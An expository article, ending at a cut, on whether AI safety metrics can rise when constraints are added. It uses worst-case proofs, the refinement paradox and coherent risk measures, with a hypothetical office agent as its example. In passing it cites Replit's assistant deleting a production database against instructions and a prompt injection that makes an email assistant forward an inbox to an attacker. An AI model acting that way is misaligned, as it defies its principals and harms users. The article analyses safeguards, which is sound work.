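# Monotonicity of safety metrics: whether adding constraints should ever raise estimated worst-case risk

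## What a monotone safety metric is

A safety metric assigns a system a number for how much harm it could do. The metric is monotone if adding a constraint to the system never raises that number. A constraint is any limit that developers or operators place on what a system does, such as a removed permission, a filter, an approval step or a written instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives a working description of an AI agent as a system that "uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks". People would ordinarily expect such an agent to have fewer ways of doing damage without an internet connection than with one, so a metric that rates the disconnected agent as more dangerous looks broken.

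Suppose an evaluator tests an agent with network access and then without it, and the version without it scores worse. The difference may be due to chance, since agents behave differently from run to run. The metric may also be flawed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its safety scores on the average severity of rule-breaking, counting only tasks in which the agent broke a rule. An agent with one mild breach (0.25) and one grave breach (1.0) averages 0.625. A constraint that prevents the mild breach raises the average to 1.0, although the agent now commits fewer breaches. The paper also measures how often breaches occur, and multiplying frequency by severity avoids this defect. Finally, the constraint itself may cause damage, for instance if the agent breaks something while trying to get around it.

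The right fix could be more runs, a different formula or a different constraint, depending on which explanation is correct. An evaluator who confuses noise with a harmful constraint will either remove a safeguard that works or keep a constraint that does harm.

### Systems, configurations and harm

A safety metric evaluates a whole system, of which the model is one part. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding when to deploy AI, uses "configured system" to mean a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, controls and operating context. Here, a configuration is the system with a particular set of constraints in force.

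Disabling a tool prevents a system from using it, but a system can disobey an instruction not to use it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A pure restriction is a constraint that removes possible behaviours and changes nothing else. Some software is designed in a way that comes close to this. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which a coding agent that delegates work passes a signed token to the child agent. Every handover intersects the parent's tools, file paths, network destinations and remaining quota with a new list, so the child's authority can never exceed the parent's. This does not guarantee a pure restriction, because the child might use its remaining authority differently.

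A behaviour is a complete course of action, everything the system does in a run from start to finish. Write $B(C)$ for the set of behaviours possible in configuration $C$, and $h(b)$ for the harm that behaviour $b$ causes. The worst-case harm of the configuration is

$$R(C) = \sup_{b \in B(C)} h(b).$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no behaviour's harm exceeds. For a finite list of behaviours, it is the largest harm on the list. It does not depend on probability, so a behaviour the system would show once in a million runs counts as much as one it shows every day.

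Realised harm is the harm the system causes through the behaviours it actually chooses. The estimate is the number an evaluator reports for worst-case harm after a finite amount of testing, usually with some elicitation, a deliberate search for the most harmful behaviour the system can be brought to show. If the harms are scored correctly, an estimate that reports the worst behaviour found can fall short of the true worst case but cannot exceed it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) similarly advise treating failure rates on safety benchmarks as lower bounds on the risk in deployment.

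### The order on configurations

Identify a configuration with the set of its constraints. Configuration $D$ is more constrained than $C$ if it has all of $C$'s constraints and at least one more. Ordering by inclusion has precedents in computer security: *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which concerns permissions for agents' tool calls, ranks a permission below another if the other already covers it, as access to a folder covers access to a subfolder. A metric $R$ is monotone if

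$$C \subseteq D \;\Longrightarrow\; R(D) \le R(C).$$

This is the weak form, in which the number never rises. The strict form requires every additional constraint to lower the number, so $R(D) < R(C)$ whenever $D$ adds a constraint to $C$. Few sensible metrics satisfy it, because many constraints are redundant. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, describes a filter that operators can add to confine the agent's network traffic to approved destinations. The filter narrows what the agent can reach when the network is on, but it "does nothing" when the network is already off. A strictly monotone metric would have to fall even when the filter has no effect.

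Deciding which of two configurations is more constrained requires comparing what each one permits, because the names of settings are a poor guide. Codex, for example, has a sandbox mode, which fixes what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which fixes when it must ask a person. In a folder the agent can write to, a stricter approval policy constrains it by making it ask before running commands it would otherwise run unprompted. In read-only mode, letting the agent ask for approval loosens the constraints, because it can then edit files if a person agrees, whereas an agent that never asks can only read.

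### An office agent with three restrictions

A hypothetical agent handles correspondence, customer records and invoices for a small company. Its owner can switch on any of three restrictions: no outbound network (N), read-only files (R), and human approval of payments (A). R alone means the read-only restriction, and $R(\cdot)$ is the worst-case harm for the configuration in the brackets.

The agent has four harmful behaviours, each with a harm score on an arbitrary scale. It can send customer records to an outsider (80), which needs the network. It can overwrite the records (50), which needs write access. It can make a wrong payment (30) if nobody has to approve payments, and it can give a wrong answer (5) under any constraints. For simplicity, payments go through an internal system that needs neither the network nor write access to files, and the human approver catches every wrong payment.

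| Restrictions in force | Harmful behaviours still possible | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|
| none | leak, overwriting, wrong payment, wrong answer | 80 |
| N | overwriting, wrong payment, wrong answer | 50 |
| R | leak, wrong payment, wrong answer | 80 |
| A | leak, overwriting, wrong answer | 80 |
| N, R | wrong payment, wrong answer | 30 |
| N, A | overwriting, wrong answer | 50 |
| R, A | leak, wrong answer | 80 |
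| N, R, A | wrong answer | 5 |

A single restriction can be added to one of these configurations in twelve ways. The worst case falls in seven of them and stays the same in five, so the metric is weakly but not strictly monotone. Payment approval on its own does not change the worst case, because the leak is still the worst outcome. Adding it to N and R lowers the worst case from 30 to 5.

The worst case is 50 under N alone and 80 under R and A together. Two restrictions leave a higher worst case than one, but this doesn't violate monotonicity, because the definition applies only when one set of constraints contains the other, and neither does here.

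These restrictions are ordinary. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex runs with its network off by default and has a read-only mode, and for its own use of the agent OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a similar leak, in which an email assistant reads a spam message containing hidden instructions (prompt injection) and forwards the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack needs an agent that processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data and can communicate externally. Under Meta's rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session.

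### Three claims that share a name

People who say that a constraint "cannot make things worse" may have any of three claims in mind. With $H(C)$ for realised harm and $\hat{R}(C)$ for the estimate, and $D$ more constrained than $C$, they are:

- the true worst case cannot rise: $R(D) \le R(C)$
- the harm actually done cannot rise: $H(D) \le H(C)$
- the reported number cannot rise: $\hat{R}(D) \le \hat{R}(C)$

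For pure restrictions, the claim about the true worst case follows from the definition, because removing members from a set cannot raise its maximum. *Risk Structures* (2019), a formal treatment of risk in autonomous machines, includes a similar lemma called "Constraints Always Refine", under which every sequence of events possible in the constrained system was already possible in the original. Meta's statement that its rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks is a claim of the same kind. It holds for attacks that need all three properties, and only while the controls work. Meta mentions that a user may blindly confirm a warning, in which case the control fails.

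Adding a constraint can increase the harm actually done even while it lowers the worst case. Suppose the unrestricted office agent never in practice leaks, overwrites or misdirects anything, but gives 10 wrong answers in 1,000 tasks, which at 5 points each makes 50 points of harm. If the owner switches off the network, the agent can no longer look things up and gives 40 wrong answers, for 200 points. The worst case has fallen from 80 to 50, but the harm done has quadrupled. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a climber whose chalk lets her get higher before she falls. If she is certain to fall, and the chalk makes her fall later and from a greater height, she is better off without it. (Chalk is not purely a restriction, since it adds to what the climber can do.) *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) allows for this possibility in its metric for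 the "safety gain" from an added monitor. The metric runs from −1 to 1 on suitably scaled scores, and a negative value means that the system was safer without the monitor.

The claim about realised harm is hard to check against experience. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from the frequency of triggering events, the probability that the whole harmful sequence follows, and the size of the harm. They use expert judgement for much of this because there is so little data on harm that AI systems have demonstrably caused.

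The reported number depends on which failures the evaluator finds. When she tests the unrestricted office agent, she might miss the leak and the overwriting, find only the wrong payment, and report 30. She then tests the agent with the network off, finds the overwriting, and reports 50. Her estimate has risen by 20 points even though the true worst case has fallen by 30. An apparent violation is any case in which the estimate is higher for the more constrained configuration, whatever the cause.

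One can also build a metric that cannot rise when constraints are added. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, measure an agent's attack surface by counting the medium-risk and high-risk tools visible to it. A weighted version counts a medium-risk tool, such as one that updates a calendar event, as 1 and a high-risk tool, such as one that transfers funds, as 4. Hiding a risky tool lowers the count and hiding a harmless search tool leaves it unchanged, so the metric is weakly monotone by arithmetic, without any testing. However, it measures only which tools the agent can see, not what the agent does with them. Iyer and Babu concede that a tool that is benign alone may be dangerous in combination with others, and their tiers do not capture this.

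Most published safety scores are even further from measuring worst-case harm. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count a leaked database and a rude reply as one failure each. A change in such a score also doesn't translate directly into a change in harm. In their example, halving a toxicity score need not halve users' exposure to harm.

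The safety literature also uses "monotone" for properties unrelated to adding constraints. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) compares states of one system and assumes, for instance, that a greater distance to an obstacle never makes a braking car less safe. *CENTRY* (2026) uses the word for a regulator's policy under which a higher risk estimate can never lead to a weaker intervention.

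### Why an AI system is not a fixed function

The table for the office agent treats its possible behaviours as a fixed list. A real AI system has no such list, and its behaviour on a given task varies for several reasons, which weaken the three claims to different degrees.

Language models normally produce text by drawing each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much this matters for agents. It tested three models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model acts) at two temperature settings, ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. Under identical settings, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten rounds. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness,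 did not help, and one model still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small numerical differences in the hardware and software that run the model are enough to make two runs diverge, often within the first few per cent of the text. Evaluators have even less control over hosted services, and *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, warns that these may vary while every visible setting stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues measured success at tasks, but there is no reason to expect counts of harmful acts to be steadier. This randomness affects realised harm and the estimate, but not the true worst case, which covers every possible behaviour, however unlikely.

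Memory makes behaviour depend on what came before. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's run by recording the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far. This level can only go up, because the agent cannot undo having read a password. Cutting the office agent's network before it opens the customer records is therefore a different intervention from cutting it after the records have gone out. The timing also matters across tests if notes from one run survive into the next.

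Behaviour also depends on context, including parts of the context that ought not to matter. Rabanser and colleagues test whether agents cope equally well with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and Yu and colleagues report that safety scores frequently shift with the phrasing of prompts. This matters for constraints because many of them change the text the model reads. Adding an instruction does this, and removing a tool usually does too, since the tool's description disappears from the prompt. The agent may then handle unrelated tasks differently.

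If the provider replaces the model between the test of $C$ and the test of $D$, the two scores describe different systems, and the difference between them cannot be attributed to the constraint. Srivastava proposes that evaluators tie every piece of evidence to the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools and permissions that produced it. A change in any of these would then prompt a review or a new test, in proportion to the size of the change.

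Adaptation is the most awkward of these because the constraint itself causes it. The agent may try another route to its goal, users may change how they work, and attackers may change what they attempt. Srivastava notes that the probability of attempted misuse responds to the controls in place, and he treats every intervention, including tightening permissions, as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Whether adaptation can raise the true worst case depends on whether the new behaviour was already possible before the constraint. If the office agent, cut off from the network, overwrites the records while looking for a workaround, it could always have done so, and the maximum stays within the old bound. If an employee who is tired of approving payments gives the agent her own banking password, the agent can now do things that were impossible before, so the approval step was not a pure restriction.

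## Why removing behaviours cannot raise the worst case, and what the proof assumes

Suppose configuration $D$ adds a pure restriction to configuration $C$. Anything the system can do in $D$, it could already do in $C$, so $B(D) \subseteq B(C)$. By the definition of $R(C)$, no behaviour in $B(C)$ causes more harm than $R(C)$. Every behaviour in $B(D)$ also belongs to $B(C)$, so none of these exceeds $R(C)$ either. $R(D)$ is the smallest number that no harm in $B(D)$ exceeds, and therefore

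$$R(D) = \sup_{b \in B(D)} h(b) \;\le\; \sup_{b \in B(C)} h(b) = R(C).$$

The proof also covers infinite sets of behaviours. It covers harm without an upper limit too, because $R(C)$ is then infinite and nothing can exceed it. It assumes that $B(D)$ contains at least one behaviour, which is true even for an agent with every tool disabled, because sitting idle is a behaviour. The evaluator doesn't need a list of the harmful behaviours.

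### Systems that act at random

An agent that acts at random has a probability for each course of action. Call a rule that fixes these probabilities a policy, and write $\Pi(C)$ for the set of policies possible in configuration $C$. The expected harm of a policy $\pi$, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$, is the average harm of its runs, weighted by their probabilities. The worst case is then

$$R^*(C) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi(C)} \mathbb{E}_\pi[h],$$

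and if $\Pi(D) \subseteq \Pi(C)$, the same proof gives $R^*(D) \le R^*(C)$. If the agent could adopt any policy whatever, $R^*(C)$ would equal $R(C)$, because some policy would choose the most harmful behaviour (or one arbitrarily close to it) every time.

The proof assumes that the sets contain policies, and removing a behaviour is not always the same as removing a policy. Suppose that on one kind of task the office agent gives a wrong answer (harm 5) 90% of the time and overwrites the records (harm 50) the other 10%, for an expected harm of 9.5. A restriction then rules out the wrong answer, and the agent overwrites the records every time, for an expected harm of 50. If the first policy was the only one possible before the restriction, the proof doesn't apply, because the new policy is not in the old set. If the agent could have adopted any mixture of the two behaviours, the proof does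 apply, and the worst case was already 50 before the restriction.

Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, builds this distinction into a language for reasoning about programs. A "demonic" choice is one the program's description leaves open, and the analyst assumes it will go the worst way. A probabilistic choice has fixed odds. In one of his examples, the secret is an open choice between 0 and 1, and an attacker guesses it by tossing a fair coin. The attacker fails half the time whatever the secret is, so restricting the secret to 0 leaves the odds unchanged. Replacing the coin toss with a guess that always matches the secret does not count as a restriction, because the odds of the toss were fixed. Under these rules, restricting a program can never lower the guaranteed probability that it ends in a secure state.

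Both versions of the proof depend on four premises:

- the constraint only removes behaviours and adds none
- the removed options belong to the side that causes harm, not to the side that prevents it
- harm belongs to single behaviours, so that each run has a harm score of its own
- the remaining behaviours are exactly as harmful as they were before

Real constraints can break any of them.

### Constraints that replace a behaviour

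*Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) uses a small programming language with an "assume" command that deletes every run in which a given condition is false. This makes the command a pure restriction. A filter on a real agent can't delete a run, because the run is already under way when the filter blocks a message, and something has to happen next. The filter therefore replaces the run that would have sent the message with a different one, which usually ends in a refusal.

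Write $r(b)$ for the run that takes the place of a blocked run $b$. If $h(r(b)) \le h(b)$ for every blocked run, the worst case cannot rise, because each harm under the filter is no greater than some harm that was possible without it. So the result carries over to filters as long as refusing is never worse than the output it replaces. (Strictly, it is enough that no refusal is worse than the old worst case.)

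Blocking an action can do more harm than allowing it if the block interrupts a task. Suppose a script makes the office agent renew the company's insurance in two steps: it cancels the old cover, then emails the application for the new one. A filter blocks the email because it contains staff dates of birth. Sending it would have done no harm, but now the company is uninsured, for a harm score of, say, 90. Without the filter, the script never stopped halfway, so the filter has added a new possible run and raised the worst case from 80 to 90. If the agent could already have stopped halfway on its own, the worst case would have been 90 from the start. For the same reason, a filter that makes a chatbot decline a question adds no new behaviour if the chatbot could always decline it.

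It therefore matters what happens when a constraint takes effect. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) discusses this for the B method, a technique for deriving programs from mathematical specifications. In B, a developer can attach a condition to an operation as a guard, in which case the operation does nothing if the condition fails. The developer can also attach it as a precondition, which only obliges the caller to check it first. If the caller doesn't, the operation may do anything. In one of the paper's examples, an operation for reading files has the precondition that the file exists. A malicious programmer can satisfy this specification with a version that, when asked for a missing file, creates a hidden file of confidential data that only an accomplice can open.

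Whether a constraint adds behaviours also depends on how much of a run the evaluator records. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. The B method requires such a rule to hold before and after each operation but not during it, so a version that briefly opens the second door during an operation passes. An evaluator who compared only the states before and after each operation would miss this new behaviour.

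### Constraints that remove a protection

In some risk assessments, one side tries to cause harm and the other tries to limit it. The harmful side, which may be an attacker or simply bad luck, picks an option $x$ from a set $X$. The protective side sees $x$ and picks a response $y$ from a set $Y$. The worst case is

$$v(X, Y) = \max_{x \in X}\; \min_{y \in Y}\; h(x, y).$$

By the subset proof, removing options from $X$ cannot raise this value. Removing options from $Y$ can raise it but never lower it, because with fewer responses available, the least harm possible for each $x$ stays the same or increases, and so does the maximum over $x$.

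In the earlier office agent example, a disk fault may corrupt the customer records. The agent can restore them from a backup, but this loses a few hours of recent entries.

| Outside event | Agent leaves the records alone | Agent restores the backup |
|---|---|---|
| no fault | 0 | 2 |
| disk fault | 60 | 10 |

With both responses available, the worst case is 10, which occurs when the fault happens and the agent restores the backup. If the owner makes the files read-only, the agent loses the protective option of restoring them, and the worst case rises to 60. If the owner instead installs hardware that rules out the fault, that also removes an option, but the worst case falls to 0.

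Making files read-only prevents the agent from overwriting the records as well as from repairing the disk fault. In the earlier table, adding this restriction when the network was already off lowered the worst case from 50 to 30. Once the evaluator includes the disk fault and counts on the agent to repair it, adding the same restriction raises the worst case from 50 to 60.

A more pessimistic evaluator would assume that the agent might fail to restore the backup even with write access. The worst-case loss from the fault is then 60 both before and after the restriction, so monotonicity holds. But this evaluator gives no credit to any safeguard that the agent operates, which makes little sense if the company installed the agent partly to handle backups.

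Cock's paper gives an example using the Monty Hall game. A prize is behind one of three doors, the contestant picks a door at random, and the host opens a different door that has no prize behind it. Cock models the hiding of the prize and the host's moves as demonic choices. He proves that a contestant who then switches to the other closed door wins with probability at least 2/3, while one who stays wins with probability 1/3. A rule against switching only removes an option, but it would double the worst-case chance of losing, from 1/3 to 2/3.

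### Harm that no single behaviour causes

The definition of worst-case harm scores each run separately. Some harms can't be scored this way because they depend on what else the system might have done.

The standard vocabulary comes from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), which models a system as the set $T$ of its traces, where a trace is the record of one run. A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or fails by itself, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. If $P$ is the set of traces that meet the requirement, the system satisfies it when $T \subseteq P$. Removing traces cannot break such a requirement, since any subset of $T$ also lies inside $P$. An upper limit on worst-case harm is a trace property, because $R(C) \le 50$ means every run causes at most 50 points of harm.

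A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring that the mean response time over all runs not exceed one second. If a system has one run that takes 0.2 seconds and another that takes 1.6, the mean is 0.9 and the system passes. Removing the fast run raises the mean to 1.6, so the system fails even though no run has become slower.

Confidentiality is the case that matters most for safety. Dardinier and Müller describe a program that adds a number $y$ to a secret number $s$ and publishes the result, $l = s + y$. If $y$ can be any integer, positive or negative, a reader who sees $l = 20$ learns nothing certain about $s$, because any secret could produce 20 with some value of $y$. If the program is restricted to $y \le 9$, the reader can work out that $s$ is at least 11, since $s = 20 - y$. The restriction only removes runs and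 leaves the others unchanged, but the reader learns more because she can rule out the removed runs.

An AI agent could leak information in this way without sending a forbidden message. Suppose the office agent declines to discuss a customer's account only because the account is under investigation or the system is overloaded. If the owner stops it from refusing because of overload, the customer can infer from any refusal that his account is under investigation.

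Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. Refinement turns a loose specification into a definite program, and in its simplest form it only removes behaviours. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the discovery to Jacob, who showed in 1989 that a correct refinement need not preserve the security of the specification. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) has an example with eight possible runs in which refinement can destroy all secrecy. A secret bit stays fixed, and a public bit may end up as 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Deleting the four runs in which the two bits end up different makes the public bit a copy of the secret. Jaeger and Hardin point out that a specification that lets an operation return either "true" or "false" also permits a program that leaks a private key, one bit per call.

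The problem also arises without a malicious programmer. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, describe a program in which several processes share a stack, a store where the last item in is the first out. With an ideal stack that completes each operation in one step, no scheduler (the component that decides which process runs next) can force a public variable to match a secret one. A published stack design, which is a valid refinement of the ideal one, takes several steps to remove an item. A scheduler can pause the removal, wait until the secret appears, and then choose an order of events that makes the public variable equal to it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, checked the multicore version of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems. They found two hidden channels for leaking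 information that researchers had already reported in the single-core version.

### Which requirements survive

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) defines a hyperproperty as subset-closed if, whenever a set of behaviours satisfies it, every subset of that set does too. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) notes that these are the hyperproperties that refinement preserves. They include all trace properties. A metric is monotone under pure restrictions exactly when, for every threshold, the requirement that it stay at or below that threshold is subset-closed.

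The logical form of a requirement often determines whether removing behaviours can break it. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) includes two definitions of confidentiality that differ in this respect. Observational determinism requires that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. Removing runs can't break this, because every pair that remains already met the requirement. Generalised noninterference is more lenient. It allows public outputs to vary, but requires that for any runs $a$ and $b$ there is a third run that combines the secret inputs of $a$ with the public inputs and outputs of $b$, so that an observer of $b$ cannot exclude the secrets of $a$. Removing runs can break this requirement by deleting the third run while leaving $a$ and $b$ in place.

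The program that publishes $s + y$ fails observational determinism even before any constraint is added, because its output varies. It satisfies generalised noninterference until someone imposes $y \le 9$. AI agents are probably in the same position. Their answers vary from run to run, so they will usually fail observational determinism, the stricter definition. They might meet the more lenient generalised noninterference, but a restriction can make them fail that too.

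We can keep monotonicity even here if we judge a system by how it might choose as well as by what it might output. Cock considers a program that stores a secret bit and then publishes 0 or 1 by an open choice. Nothing in its description prevents that choice from always matching the secret, so he counts the program as insecure from the start, and no refinement can make it worse. By this standard, the program that publishes $s + y$ was never safe, because an unrestricted program could always have kept $y$ below 10. Attiya and Enea similarly define a stronger kind of refinement that preserves hyperproperties. It compares ways of choosing instead of single runs, by requiring every scheduler of the refined system to have a counterpart in the original that produces the same observations.

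This is again the worst case over policies, with the same limits. If a random generator with fixed odds supplies $y$, no policy in the original system could keep $y$ below 10, and imposing that limit creates a new system. If the choice of $y$ is left open, monotonicity holds, but only because the evaluator has already given the unrestricted program the worst possible score. Cock calls the case in his own example hopeless. For an agent whose refusals only sometimes signal an investigation, an evaluator using this standard would report a complete leak before the owner changed anything, and would miss that the change made matters worse for customers.

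### Remaining behaviours that become more harmful

The proof uses the same harm function $h$ for both configurations, so it assumes that each remaining behaviour does exactly as much harm as before. For example, a wrong payment might cause harm of 30 while the accounts department checks the bank statements, but 100 if the department stops checking because it trusts a new approval step. The worst case may then rise even though the set of behaviours has shrunk.

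### Why the worst case need not fall

Even when all four premises hold, the proof guarantees only that the worst case won't rise. The worst case falls only if a constraint removes every behaviour with the highest risk, and many useful constraints leave at least one.

As a worked case, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, scored five open-source AI projects against 54 attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An assessor rates up to 15 security controls in each project from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). A formula converts these ratings into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each technique, and a technique gets a 3 if any of its core defences is missing. A technique's score is its feasibility times its impact, which the team fixed at 2 for every technique. A project's worst-case score is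 its highest technique score, so it can't exceed 6.

The team then recalculated everything as if each project had raised a package of up to eight controls, including vulnerability scanning and plans for rolling back a faulty release, to the top rating. The total score across all techniques fell by between 7% and 18% in each project, but the worst-case score stayed at 6 in all five. In KServe, software for running AI models, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9, but 19 techniques stayed at the highest level. Huang and colleagues attribute such cases to missing core defences outside the package, such as access control, limits on request rates and detection of abuse.

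This hardening was hypothetical, but two real changes gave a similar result. The team copied KServe and another project, vLLM, and added an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic code scan. In each copy, one technique dropped from feasibility level 1 to 0, and the number of techniques at level 3 did not change.

A strict fall in the worst case is too much to require, since this metric is not broken and the package is not worthless even though the worst case did not fall. Huang and colleagues require only that stronger controls never increase feasibility. They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for a counterexample for each of the 54 techniques, and it found none. This establishes monotonicity for the formula, but not for the actual security of the projects.

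A strict version, in which every improvement lowers the score, would be impossible for their worst-case score. Fifteen controls with three steps each allow 45 improvements in a row, but the score has only four possible values (0, 2, 4 and 6), so it can fall at most three times in a row. Replacing the maximum with a sum allows more values but still doesn't guarantee that every improvement lowers the score. When the team tried a harsher formula, in which a defence is only as strong as the weakest control behind it, the sum stayed at its maximum of 324 in all five projects, with or without the hardening.

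## Which risk measures are monotone and which are not

A risk measure is a formula that summarises the harms of all runs in one number. Some common risk measures can give a higher number after a change that makes no run worse. We assume here that the evaluator knows all harms and probabilities exactly, so chance in testing does not affect the result.

A scenario $\omega$ fixes the agent's circumstances and the result of its random draws, and $X(\omega)$ is the harm the system causes in that scenario. A risk measure $\rho$ turns the harms across all scenarios, $X$, into a single number $\rho(X)$. If the scenarios cover every behaviour possible in a configuration, the largest value of $X$ is the worst-case harm. The average, $\mathbb{E}[X]$, is the expected realised harm per run.

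### Axioms from finance and robotics

Banks face the same problem when they decide how much capital to hold against possible losses. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that risk measures for robots need these four properties and two more. They imagine an agency that demands a deposit, $\rho(X)$, before a robot may operate, to cover the costs the robot might cause.

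| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if $X(\omega) \le Y(\omega)$ for every $\omega$, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ | a robot that never costs more than another, whatever happens, needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ | a certain extra cost of $c$ adds exactly $c$ to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta X) = \beta \rho(X)$ for $\beta \ge 0$ | doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
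| Subadditivity | $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ | two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | if $(X(\omega) - X(\omega'))(Y(\omega) - Y(\omega')) \ge 0$ for all $\omega, \omega'$, then $\rho(X + Y) = \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ | two robots whose costs rise and fall together get no discount |
| Law invariance | if $X$ and $Y$ have the same distribution, then $\rho(X) = \rho(Y)$ | the deposit depends on how likely each cost is, and not on which scenario brings it |

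The first four rows are the axioms of coherence. Measures that satisfy all six are called distortion risk metrics. Majumdar and Pavone also require costs to be expressed in money, because it is unclear what adding or doubling means on an arbitrary scale. Monotonicity only requires the evaluator to say which of two harms is greater.

### From outcomes to constraints

The monotonicity axiom compares outcomes, whereas a monotone safety metric compares configurations. Let $X_C$ be the harms in configuration $C$ and $X_D$ the harms after someone adds a constraint. If

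$$X_D(\omega) \le X_C(\omega) \text{ for every } \omega,$$

then any measure that satisfies the axiom gives $\rho(X_D) \le \rho(X_C)$. Monotonicity in outcomes therefore yields monotonicity in constraints whenever the constraint makes no scenario worse.

Some constraints don't meet this condition. One restriction stopped the office agent from giving wrong answers, but the agent overwrote the records instead, which made most scenarios worse. Expected harm satisfies the monotonicity axiom, and it rose in that case because the agent really did more damage.

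A metric can also be monotone in constraints without being monotone in outcomes. Suppose a metric is the highest value of some risk measure over all the policies the agent could adopt. The subset proof shows that this value cannot rise when a constraint only removes policies, however badly designed the risk measure is. But many constraints make a behaviour milder instead of removing it, as when a payment limit reduces the harm of a wrong payment from 30 to 10. The subset proof does not cover these cases, so an evaluator needs monotonicity in outcomes as well.

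In practice an evaluator can rarely replay the same scenario with and without the constraint. She has one set of runs from each configuration and no way of pairing them. Law invariance solves this problem. It is then enough that, for every level of harm $t$,

$$P(X_D > t) \le P(X_C > t).$$

To see why, suppose each configuration has 100 equally likely runs, ranked from most to least harmful. The condition means that each constrained run is no more harmful than the unconstrained run of the same rank. A law-invariant measure gives the same number however the runs are paired, so the evaluator can pair them by rank and apply the axiom.

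### Four measures that pass

The maximum harm is monotone, since lowering some harms and raising none cannot raise the largest. Expected harm is also monotone, because it multiplies each scenario's harm by a probability, which is never negative. A one-in-a-million leak with a harm of 80 makes the maximum at least 80 but adds only 0.00008 to expected harm. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that passengers would accept a self-driving car on the assurance that it does not crash on average. They also note that a car designed to rule out any crash would have to stay in the garage.

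Value at risk lies between these extremes. At level $\alpha$, it is the smallest harm that the system exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{z : P(X > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

Lowering harms can only lower the probability of exceeding any given $z$, so value at risk is monotone too. Its weakness is that it does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are. Majumdar and Pavone give this example:

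| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot's cost | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second robot's cost | 1 | 1.99 | 10,000,000,000 |

At $\alpha = 0.3$, value at risk is 2 for the first robot and 1.99 for the second, so the second looks safer. This is consistent with the axiom because the second robot does better in one scenario and worse in another. But a safety team relying on value at risk would favor a constraint that improved ordinary cases by 0.01 and caused a catastrophe one time in five.

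Conditional value at risk, also known as expected shortfall, is the average harm in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$ this is about 2.67 for the first robot and 6.7 billion for the second. The measure is monotone because it averages values at risk, each of which is monotone. It equals expected harm when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the maximum harm as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) recommend such tail measures for robots that must take some risk to be useful, such as one searching rubble for survivors. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision likewise replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in its guidelines on market risk.

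Conditional value at risk satisfies all six axioms. By a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone cite, every distortion risk metric is a weighted average of conditional values at risk at different levels $\alpha$. An evaluator who finds the maximum too harsh and the average too lenient can therefore report the midpoint of the two and keep monotonicity. Wang and Zitikis (2020) single out conditional value at risk with only four axioms: monotonicity, law invariance, prudence and no reward for concentrating risks.

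Coherent measures are also worst cases in a different sense. Each one is the highest expected harm over some set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability assignments:

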